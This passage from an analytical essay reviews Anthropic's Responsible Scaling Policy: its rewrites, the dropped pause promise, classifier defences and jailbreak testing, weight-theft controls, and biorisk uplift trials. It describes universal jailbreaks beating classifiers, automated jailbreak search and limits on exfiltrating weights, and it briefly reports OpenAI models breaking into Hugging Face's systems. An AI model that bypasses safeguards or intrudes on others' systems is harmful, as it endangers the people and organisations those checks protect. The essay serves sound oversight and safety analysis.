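Version 3.4 followed in July 2026 and was still the newest one that Anthropic listed on 2 December.

Anthropic loosened some rules after small failures to meet them. In reviewing its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It also found that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and it responded by tracking those gaps without changing the rule. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and they do seem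 minor. It also disclosed them itself, which suggests that it wasn't trying to hide its failures.

The May 2025 change is harder to assess. ASL-3 security was supposed to protect model weights from most attackers, except highly sophisticated employees working under a foreign state's control. Version 2.2 widened the exception to cover all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It took effect on 14 May, and the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards later that month.

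Karnofsky's account offers a partial defence of the amendment. Some people at Anthropic had thought the standard required security that even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights couldn't defeat, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had always read it as something easier, which he thinks the company probably met even without one of the main security measures it built. If so, the amendment settled an old ambiguity, but it did so in the easier direction and just before the standard came into force. Either way, an employee or a thief working with one could plausibly steal the weights, and Anthropic could declare that it had met ASL-3 without having to show that it could stop them.

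### What version 3.0 changed

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that this implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed that language. It split the old requirements into measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry.

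Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would protect its most capable future models from theft by states. That standard, roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND, is now a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research. The company says it could have defined the policy's higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

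Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, and it still promises to delay development, but only if it has a clear lead over its competitors. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to start from strict safeguards that it might relax if rivals did less, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding it hard to show its models had not reached. Under version 2.2, if a model could do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the threshold was removed, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this work, but admitted that this was becoming harder to judge and more subjective than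 it would like. Little analysis was lost in this case, because the company had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered similar ground, but it was no longer obliged to produce such an analysis the next time.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Karnofsky explained the change by arguing that a rigid promise helps only if its author can predict the right course of action years ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the promise forces the company to do something useless or harmful, and people follow the rule to the letter while losing sight of its purpose. He had also come to think that good rigid commitments were harder to write than he'd expected.

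He also argued that the promise to pause was distorting the assessments that were supposed to trigger it. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would require it to stop or slow down, which would do the company great harm and, in his view, bring the public little benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led the company to make unreasonable judgements, but he expected it to report risks more honestly if an unwelcome finding no longer had such severe consequences.

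This is a serious argument, but Karnofsky's solution isn't the only one it supports. The pressure arises because the company both makes the judgement and bears the penalty for an unwelcome finding. One remedy is to reduce that penalty, as version 3.0 did. Another is to keep it but have someone else make the judgement. Anthropic was moving towards outside review, but at that time it had little experience with it and doubted that suitable organisations existed.

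Many of the critics agreed that the old policy couldn't work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called it unworkable and thought Anthropic should never have published it. But he complained that the company had benefited from a promise and should now answer for breaking it. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast, and that some said the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models against state hackers. He believes this made working at Anthropic more respectable among people worried about AI and took pressure off its staff.

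Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to act on the old promise. But he argued that people had relied on that promise and that breaking it would make future agreements between companies, or with governments, harder to reach. He said that if the promise depended on what rivals did, Anthropic should have said so prominently from the start. He thinks it should now describe its policy as a set of intentions. He also said he'd publicly admit to being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is debatable whether a six-week delay to pretraining meets that test.

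Anthropic's employees disagreed about what they had promised. Karnofsky regretted that the original policy had given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that many staff, including himself, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they should have, and called this poor judgement. He also pointed out that no version of the policy had defined what a "commitment" was or what should happen if the company changed one. Hubinger, who in 2023 had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear, said after the rewrite that he had meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that they would never move. That is a defensible reading of his words, but it would have done little to reassure a reader who wanted to know whether the company would stop.

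Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a clear promise would have drawn much more scrutiny than publishing a report that admits to high risk. But they had already doubted that the company would pause. They thought it could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later invoke the exception for reckless rivals, or drop it and explain why. They preferred that it drop the promise openly, because the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little to the danger.

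They also thought that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. The company had options between an unlimited pause and no binding promise at all. It could also have promised to delay a launch by up to, say, two months to finish a safeguard. The delays it announced in November suggest that it could have managed this.

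### When the threshold arrived

Events soon partly tested Karnofsky's claim about honesty. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended share prospectus of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The current policy defines that threshold as AI progress at twice its normal pace, with automation plausibly a major cause. The company based its finding on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

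This closely resembles the highest research threshold in the old policy, which Karnofsky said would have required a pause or slowdown. The current policy requires the company to pursue its security and alignment plans and submit its risk assessments to outside review. The company declared that it had crossed the threshold nine months after removing the main penalty for doing so, based on a forecast it could easily have disputed. This is what we would expect if Karnofsky's argument is right, but critics can cite the same sequence as proof that the company dropped its promise just before it would have mattered.

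Anthropic could have been more open about the declaration, however. Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages, and the prospectus doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. Companies can also be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so securities law, as well as the new policy, may help explain the candour. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. So there's no strong evidence that Anthropic declared too late, but even with the penalty removed, it was hard to judge whether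 the company had crossed the threshold.

### Two companies with the same policy

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have identical frameworks. Each promises to launch a model only if its filter is "robust" against people seeking help with biological weapons. Alder's staff wrote the policy because they fear a biological attack, while Birch copied it to reassure customers.

Both companies test their filters and get mixed results, and neither clearly breaks the rule. At Alder, an engineer reports that the filter misses questions in Portuguese, and the team delays the launch by three weeks to fix it. Birch runs the usual tests in English, calls the filter robust and launches on time.

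Now suppose both adopt a stricter rule, under which the filter must block 99% of a fixed list of 1,000 attacks. The rule makes Birch safer by forcing it to improve its filter, although Birch will probably tune the filter to the list. It might make Alder less safe, because Alder's engineers have to work on the filter even if they'd rather fix a worse weakness they've just found elsewhere.

Karnofsky writes rules for companies like Alder. He says frameworks work mostly through people who take them seriously, and that nobody understands the risks well enough to write a policy that would make a company safe if none of its staff cared. For companies like Birch, he relies on outsiders to compare what each company does. His critics worry that they can't tell the two kinds of company apart, because Alder and Birch publish the same text.

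A company can also change from one type into the other. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before November 2026, and the company now has public shareholders. But it has also moved staff into safety work, as one would expect of Alder. One purpose of a rigid promise is to bind a company after the people who made the promise leave, but it does this poorly if their successors can amend it.

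### Which routes need a firm promise

A framework can reduce risk in several ways without a binding promise. A public target that is embarrassing to miss may be enough to make a company give safeguards higher priority, as Karnofsky claims, provided the company can't quietly lower the target. Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening its goals merely because it can't meet them. Capability tests can produce useful evidence whether or not the company has promised to act on it, and if Karnofsky is right about the pressure on assessments, a drastic promise makes that evidence worse. Rivals can copy a working filter, and lawmakers can require one, even if its inventor never promised to keep it. But other companies can also copy a retreat, and Williams and Freund worry that they will cite version 3.0 as an excuse for weakening their own policies.

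Outside scrutiny depends on firm promises about procedure, such as publishing risk assessments on time and keeping old versions of the policy available. These promises are easier to keep than a promise to pause, because their cost rises much more slowly as the company's models become more valuable.

A company's leaders can decide on a short delay at the time, as Anthropic's did in November. Their judgement is a less reliable basis for a pause of a year or more, which would be required when it was most expensive and they had the strongest reasons to reconsider. Joint restraint requires even firmer promises. If a company slows down because its rivals have promised to do the same, it loses ground if one of them rewrites its policy, so it needs to know in advance that they can't, or at least that it would find out in time to respond.

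## Making safeguards a launch requirement inside the company

A company can sincerely want a safeguard and still not have it ready by launch day, because the work depends on teams that mainly do other work. A public target is supposed to help with this.

Suppose an engineer wants every answer from her company's model to pass through a filter for weapons information. The team that runs the servers complains that the filter slows answers down, and the sales team wants an exemption for a drug company. Neither team opposes safety, but each has its own budget and launch dates, and the engineer has no authority over them. After two months of requests, the filter covers half of the company's products.

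Now suppose the company has publicly said that its next model won't be safe to launch without the filter. The filter takes priority over unannounced work, and the launch date becomes its deadline. A senior executive is responsible for getting it finished. If the server team refuses to help, the engineer can take the dispute to that executive, and the server team has to explain why slightly faster answers matter more than the company's safety standard.

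At Anthropic, that executive is the Responsible Scaling Officer. Karnofsky, who advised the officer, says the policy worked mainly because everyone knew the goal was public and had the leadership's support, so anything that endangered it met resistance. He doesn't think the staff ever sacrificed all their other objectives for that goal, even when the policy could have forced a pause.

A launch requirement reduces risk only if its target is achievable. Otherwise people will give up on it or look for a way around it. It also has to be the right target, or the company will work hard on the wrong thing. Leaders have to back it when it becomes expensive. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), written eight months after the policy began, called strong executive backing essential. Enough staff also have to care about the target's purpose, because executives can't check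 every decision and people can usually satisfy the wording of a goal without achieving much.

### The ASL-3 classifiers

Anthropic and Karnofsky claim the ASL-3 deployment standard as the main success. It is meant to stop people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, from getting a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. Models already refuse such requests, but users can often get around the refusal with a jailbreak, an input designed to bypass a model's safety training. Someone making a weapon would need answers to many questions, so Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all of them.

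Anthropic's solution was to use two classifiers, one that checks what the user writes and one that checks what the model writes back. Either can block the exchange. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generated many examples of both kinds, including translated examples and imitations of known jailbreaks. The company also trained the classifiers on harmless questions to reduce false alarms.

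In the first test described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical.

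Anthropic then built a cheaper version and tested it on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts. Its classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

The classifiers did less well in a public demonstration in February 2025. They held out for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had got detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Some conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real terrorist would have to find out in a laboratory, and Anthropic didn't fix weaknesses during the week, though it could in normal operation. Even so,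 the result shows that the classifiers make an attack harder but not impossible.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor, works in two stages. A program called a probe, which needs very little computing, screens every conversation by reading signals inside the model as it runs. If something looks suspicious, a more powerful classifier examines the question and answer together, which helps it recognise harmful answers that look harmless on their own. Judging the two together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in human testing, but doing this for every conversation would have required 50% more computing. Anthropic estimates that screening with the probe first reduces the increase to about 1%.

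| | First version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Human testing | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours (public demonstration) | No universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours |

The improvements in cost and false refusals are clear. The last row is weaker evidence of improved security than it seems. If testers found universal jailbreaks at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would have about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours, so the successor could have passed this test without being any harder to break. The testers and conditions also differed. Anthropic's somewhat better evidence is that testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

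Karnofsky lists other jobs besides the research that had to go right, in parts of the company with different managers and priorities. People had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, make them run smoothly and cheaply, and update those systems as the classifiers changed. Others had to handle complaints about false alarms and decide which customers to exempt. Someone also had to make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers.

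All six of those jobs have to get done, so the chances of failure add up. If each job independently has an 80% chance of getting done properly, all six get done only 26% of the time. If a public target raises each chance to 97%, all six get done 83% of the time. This is why Karnofsky thinks weak protection is the usual outcome without a shared goal, even at a company where many people care about protection.

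The pressure can also continue after launch. When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they met the standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later discussed exemptions or changes to the classifiers, they often pointed out that the company would have to explain these in the next update. The report didn't rule out any particular change, but it made it harder to weaken the safeguards gradually.

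### Would Anthropic have built them anyway?

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very like its policy. He says researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of the policy. He was in a good position to know, though he was judging a policy he had helped to design.

Earlier documents support him to some extent. The 2024 reflections describe classifier research as part of the plan for ASL-3. When Anthropic announced the classifiers in February 2025, three months before it activated the standard, it said it hoped to use them to deploy models that had crossed the policy's weapons threshold. So the company did not invent the connection between the classifiers and the policy afterwards. But it might have described the work in the policy's terms even if it would have done the work anyway.

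The cost of the first version is better evidence that the policy had an effect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that computing costs and false refusals made the original system less practical to deploy. A company interested only in profit would have had little reason to use a system that raised its computing costs by almost a quarter and annoyed some of its customers, though it might well accept a 1% increase to avoid lawsuits or a scandal. The policy may therefore have mattered most at the beginning, when it gave researchers a reason to keep working on an expensive system until it was cheap to run.

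OpenAI and Google DeepMind can't serve as a comparison group of companies without such a policy because, according to Anthropic, both adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. Anthropic also says that some companies have since put in similar classifiers for biological weapons. Any rivals that built similar safeguards may have done so because of their own frameworks, because Anthropic had shown that it was possible, or because any large AI company would eventually have wanted such a filter, and we can't tell which from the similarity between the companies.

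Comparing Anthropic's safeguards across subjects gives slightly better evidence that the standard drove the work. The company's strongest classifiers cover a narrow range of chemical and biological information, which the standard was written to address. General concern about misuse might instead have led to moderate protection across many subjects. But the policy singled out chemical and biological weapons because they were among the most dangerous uses of a model, so a careful company might have started with them even without the policy.

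So the policy probably got the classifiers ready sooner and made them stronger. It's less clear that this was the best use of the effort. Karnofsky is quite uncertain whether it was worth the energy, and wonders whether moderate resistance to jailbreaks on more subjects would have been better. He values the episode partly as practice for defending against worse kinds of misuse.

### Protecting the weights

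The ASL-3 standard also covered theft of the weights, where the results were more mixed. In May 2024, about 8% of Anthropic's employees worked in areas related to security. The company said the policy had been especially valuable in helping the security team set priorities and justify changes to how other people worked. At the time, it considered attacks through employees' devices the greatest danger, so it worked on giving staff access to the weights only for limited periods and only with the approval of more than one person.

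Much of the later effort went into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because model weights are such large files, these limits make them slow to steal. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, copying them takes more than nine days, and the security team has a good chance of noticing. Anthropic said it expected eventually to lower the limits enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems.

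To limit outgoing data without halting normal work, the company had to find out what was leaving and why, which also made it better at detecting and responding to attacks. But the limits do little to protect small amounts of information, such as a description of a new training method that fits in an email. They also do little against an attacker who wants to tamper with a model, since that doesn't require taking anything out.

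Karnofsky considers the controls a reasonable bet, but he isn't sure that theft of the weights deserved so much more attention than other security problems. He worries that the company neglected the "unsexy" side of security, meaning the many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack. A strong defense in one area does little to stop attackers who can get in another way. The target may have been effective at getting people to work but directed too much of that work toward preventing weight theft.

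The confusion over whether the standard covered skilled insiders also made the target less useful, because a team can't work backwards from a target that its members understand differently. If Karnofsky is right, the easier reading of the standard didn't require the bandwidth controls, and the company couldn't have met the harder one even with them.

### Preparing for ASL-4

Karnofsky describes the next level as a failure. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models needing protection against state hackers would arrive within two years, and he thought the company couldn't be ready that soon without something close to a pause.

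Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with RAND's report on securing model weights. The report's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop the world's most capable institutions even when the theft is a top priority for them. RAND found that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. This shows that a single company can't reach SL5 by working harder. It doesn't prove that ASL-4 was impossible, since Anthropic's policy implied something closer to the level below SL5.

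Anthropic also never published the definition of ASL-4 that it had promised in 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the definition was still missing in May 2025, when the company applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even if that defence is fair, managers can't assign people and set deadlines to meet a standard that hasn't been written.

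Karnofsky says the urgency and focus of the work on ASL-3 disappeared. The company could gamble on projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or it could improve security bit by bit and hope it wouldn't have to meet the standard soon.

The company could relieve the pressure of the ASL-3 target by finishing the safeguards. It couldn't do that for ASL-4, so the target no longer led to better safeguards, and people felt pressure over the risk assessments instead. Karnofsky says he felt this himself.

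The embarrassment of missing a target is supposed to make the company safer, but it can also make the company's judgement less reliable. Having an outsider do the assessment would help with this bias, but it wouldn't make the safeguard any easier to build.

### Ambitious but achievable goals

Karnofsky concludes that a target works best if it is ambitious but achievable. He says, as an analogy, that he would run five kilometres faster if he were trying to beat his personal best than if he were trying to set a world record. He adds that people should be unlikely to regret the goal, since a company can put a lot of energy into something that turns out not to matter.

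Following this advice may not be enough. The old targets were based on what would keep the risk low. If a company instead bases its targets on what its teams can finish in a year, it might meet all of them on time while the danger grows faster than the protection. Anthropic now presents the measures it thinks would keep the risk low as advice to the industry, so nobody at Anthropic has to deliver them by a certain date.

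The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic introduced with its new policy in February 2026, puts Karnofsky's advice into practice. The company says it hopes the Roadmap will work as a forcing function for projects that need many departments. The public version omits some sensitive details, but all full-time employees can read the complete text. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz suspected that the company kept these goals out of the policy itself because it would change them often.

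It did change them often, though not always for the worse. Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording, so outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it did:

| Goal | Original target date | What happened by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two by 2 April |
| Plan for working under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; "broadly" done, with little work on physical security |
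| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Done |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March; no further public goal followed |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as done on 8 July |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that beats outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
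| Broad improvements to security | 1 July 2027 | Under way; extended to data centres and computing platforms |

Some of the completed goals were easy. Anthropic had said it was highly confident that it could choose its security projects and write its report on data. Finishing those two shows that the company can keep to a schedule, but not that the Roadmap made it do anything difficult.

The automated search for jailbreaks is a better test because Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it and specified in advance how to judge success. Anthropic compared the new system with human participants in its bounty programmes on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. Anthropic finished the work almost three months early.

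If an automated system can outperform the best human attackers, it can improve testing, but the limited success of humans in earlier tests becomes weaker evidence that the classifiers would stop a well-equipped attacker. The release delay that Anthropic announced in November shows that it still treated the classifiers as a launch requirement but now needed better ones than those that had met the standard in 2025.

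Anthropic said it delayed the security plan because it had moved people to the broad improvements, which it expected to do more for safety, and because early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. If so, the company did what Karnofsky had wanted and put ordinary security ahead of an impressive project. But almost any missed deadline can be explained as a change of priorities, and the company's promise not to weaken goals merely because it can't carry them out depends on its own account of its reasons. It mostly met the new September deadline, which makes its explanation more plausible.

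The goal on Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, went worst. The company kept the published text current and made interpretability an important part of its alignment tests. It also tried checking training data against the constitution, but stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That decision was sensible, but Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than intended, and it retired the goal without replacing it. In October the Roadmap therefore had no dated goal specifically for alignment, even though six weeks later the company considered alignment important enough to delay pretraining its next model.

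A company that prefers goals it can define and meet will tend to choose them from the areas where progress is easiest to measure, which is a weakness of this approach. For example, it is relatively easy to tell when a jailbreak finder is better than human testers, and much harder to tell when a model is aligned.

### Leaders and staff

Even a well-chosen target depends on people who are willing to challenge a launch. Anthropic's policy may help attract them. Amodei says many of the company's hires joined because it was known for some responsible practice. But employees who joined because of a safety policy also have a reason to leave if they stop believing in it.

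Some employees did leave in 2026. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over AI safety, spoke at the protest outside its headquarters in November. At OpenAI, David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

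A few departures from companies of this size don't show that too few committed people remain, but Robinson's matters more than a single departure usually would because of the job he did. If employees hesitate to weaken a safeguard because they will have to explain it in the next report, that hesitation depends largely on who writes the report and whether that person can insist on an honest explanation.

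Bengio's advice conflicts with Karnofsky's view that frameworks work mostly through employees who take them seriously. If those employees left, the policies would remain published, but fewer people would object when a team wanted to skip a safeguard. The case for staying is weaker if leaders overrule such objections anyway, or if safety-minded staff mainly make a company look more responsible than it is. An employee deciding whether to stay might consider what happened the last time someone tried to delay a launch.

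The staff transfers that Anthropic announced in November went in the other direction. The company was still moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, to safety and security work. Rojas reports that they came from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards good results) and running the models, so the company gave up valuable capacity to develop and run models.

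This is strong evidence that the company's leaders were willing to make sacrifices for safety, but weaker evidence that the framework made them willing. In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had convinced him the company had to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer as it became better at building its own successors, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He didn't attribute the change to a threshold in the policy. The policy may still have made it easier to act on his decision, because the company already had safety teams and unfinished goals to assign people to.

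The transfers also can't replace employees who care about the purpose of a safeguard. Someone who moves from pretraining to security brings useful skills and may know better than anyone how new controls will interfere with research. But the classifiers also depended on people who stayed in their old jobs, such as engineers who had to accept a slower system and salespeople who had to refuse a customer.

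## Using capability tests to build agreement about risk

A framework can also reduce risk by influencing people outside the company. If a developer announces that its new model can guide a student through making a dangerous virus, a rival might run the same test, get the same result and build a filter. Officials who had dismissed the danger might read the evidence and require every company to have such a filter. Anthropic hoped for something like this. When a model reached an important threshold, the company would add its own safeguards and use its test results to press other companies and governments to act.

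Capability tests can build agreement about risk only if they measure the danger itself and the results arrive while the model still matters. The threshold has to be clear enough that people who disagree about AI can agree on whether a model has crossed it. The audience also has to trust a finding from the company that sells the model, and then act on it.

### Why tests reassure more easily than they alarm

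Most capability tests are much easier than making a weapon, so developers learn more from a low score than from a high one. This limitation mattered little while models scored poorly. Karnofsky (2024) warned in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that as models improved, easy tests would provide neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 95% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones pass a quick test of biological knowledge:

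| | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Passes the test | 190 | 480 | 28% |
| Fails the test | 10 | 320 | 3% |

Failing the test cuts the chance that a model is dangerous to less than a sixth of what it was, while passing raises it by less than half. The test also becomes less informative as harmless models learn more biology. If 95% of them pass too, a pass leaves the chance at exactly 20%, where it started, and researchers call the test saturated.

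This is how a developer ends up in the grey zone that Karnofsky described. At first its models fail the quick tests, which gives it a good argument that they are safe. Once they start to pass, it no longer has that argument, but it doesn't have a good argument that they are dangerous either. A 28% chance that a model could help someone start a pandemic is enough reason for a careful company to install a filter, but it's a poor basis for asking a sceptical government to regulate an industry or a rival to give up sales.

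A harder test would help. Suppose 80% of dangerous models pass it but only 10% of harmless ones do. If the errors on the two tests are unrelated, a model that passes both has a 76% chance of being dangerous. Karnofsky proposed backing up cheaper, more practical tests with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year. In one example, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that succeeded might still be harmless in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to find out, so he thought the company should treat the danger as a strong possibility and act on it.

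### The tests behind the ASL-3 decision

Before launching Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a test that was closer to a limit eval. It was an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who have only ordinary resources. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group's average score was 25%, compared with 42% for people using the less capable Sonnet 4 and 63% for people using Opus 4.

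Opus 4 therefore multiplied scores by about 2.5. Anthropic concluded that an uplift of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable, and that one of 5 times or more would add significantly to it. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but too close to it for the company to rule out the danger. The trial was also too small to measure the uplift precisely. Taking both groups' margins of error at their extremes gives an uplift anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times, a range that includes both thresholds. And because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4 times, which is below the upper threshold.

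The other tests didn't settle the matter:

| Test | Where Anthropic drew the line | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules danger out; above 80% suggests it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22% | Above the line, as an older model already was |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 |
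| Designing viral DNA that evades screening | A workable design that also evades screening | One or the other, never both |

Deloitte's specialists also questioned the model over three days. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the uplift trial had made a critical error too.

Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that Opus 4 needed them, and said it might remove them if it concluded that the model didn't. That was a sensible way to handle the risk, but it made for a weak announcement, because building agreement through capability tests requires a company to say that a model has crossed a line, and Anthropic could only say that it wasn't sure. The warning still reached the public. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at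 Anthropic* that the company's chief scientist thought the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic. The next month, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether tests like these measure the danger at all.

Outsiders had limited means of answering it. Anthropic keeps some thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive, although its outside testing partners see the complete assessment. Secrecy is right for anything that would help an attacker, but it means the public must take part of the case on trust. Readers also could not easily compare the finding with results from other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial of this kind at only one of seven leading companies, Anthropic.

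### From written plans to laboratory work

Making a virus takes more than a good plan. Biologists also rely on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, such as telling from the look of a dish whether its cells are healthy. If novices can't learn these skills from text, a model that improves their plans may barely increase the danger.

In a small 2024 test described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts thought. The test was too small and simple to show much, so Anthropic helped sponsor a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

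The nonprofit Active Site ran that trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone with harmless substitute materials on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off, while the rest had the internet without AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

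Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

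The trial does not show that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Its results are consistent with a model that slightly hinders novices and with one that doubles their success. They make a very large effect unlikely, at least for those models and those users.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for work done on a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and with AI they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help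 they could have. The intervals from the two studies don't overlap, but this study measured answers and the other measured finished laboratory work.

Tacit knowledge may explain part of the gap, since participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube, where they could watch someone's hands, as more helpful than any single model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) also found frequent bad advice in the participants' conversations with the models, such as recommendations of the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them. Models from 2026 got these right. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that inexperience is a poor defence because the simplest way to misuse biology requires only foundational laboratory skills.

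The trial may be reassuring for years if novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, but it may have stopped being reassuring within months if the cause was bad advice.

### Why a slow study describes an old model

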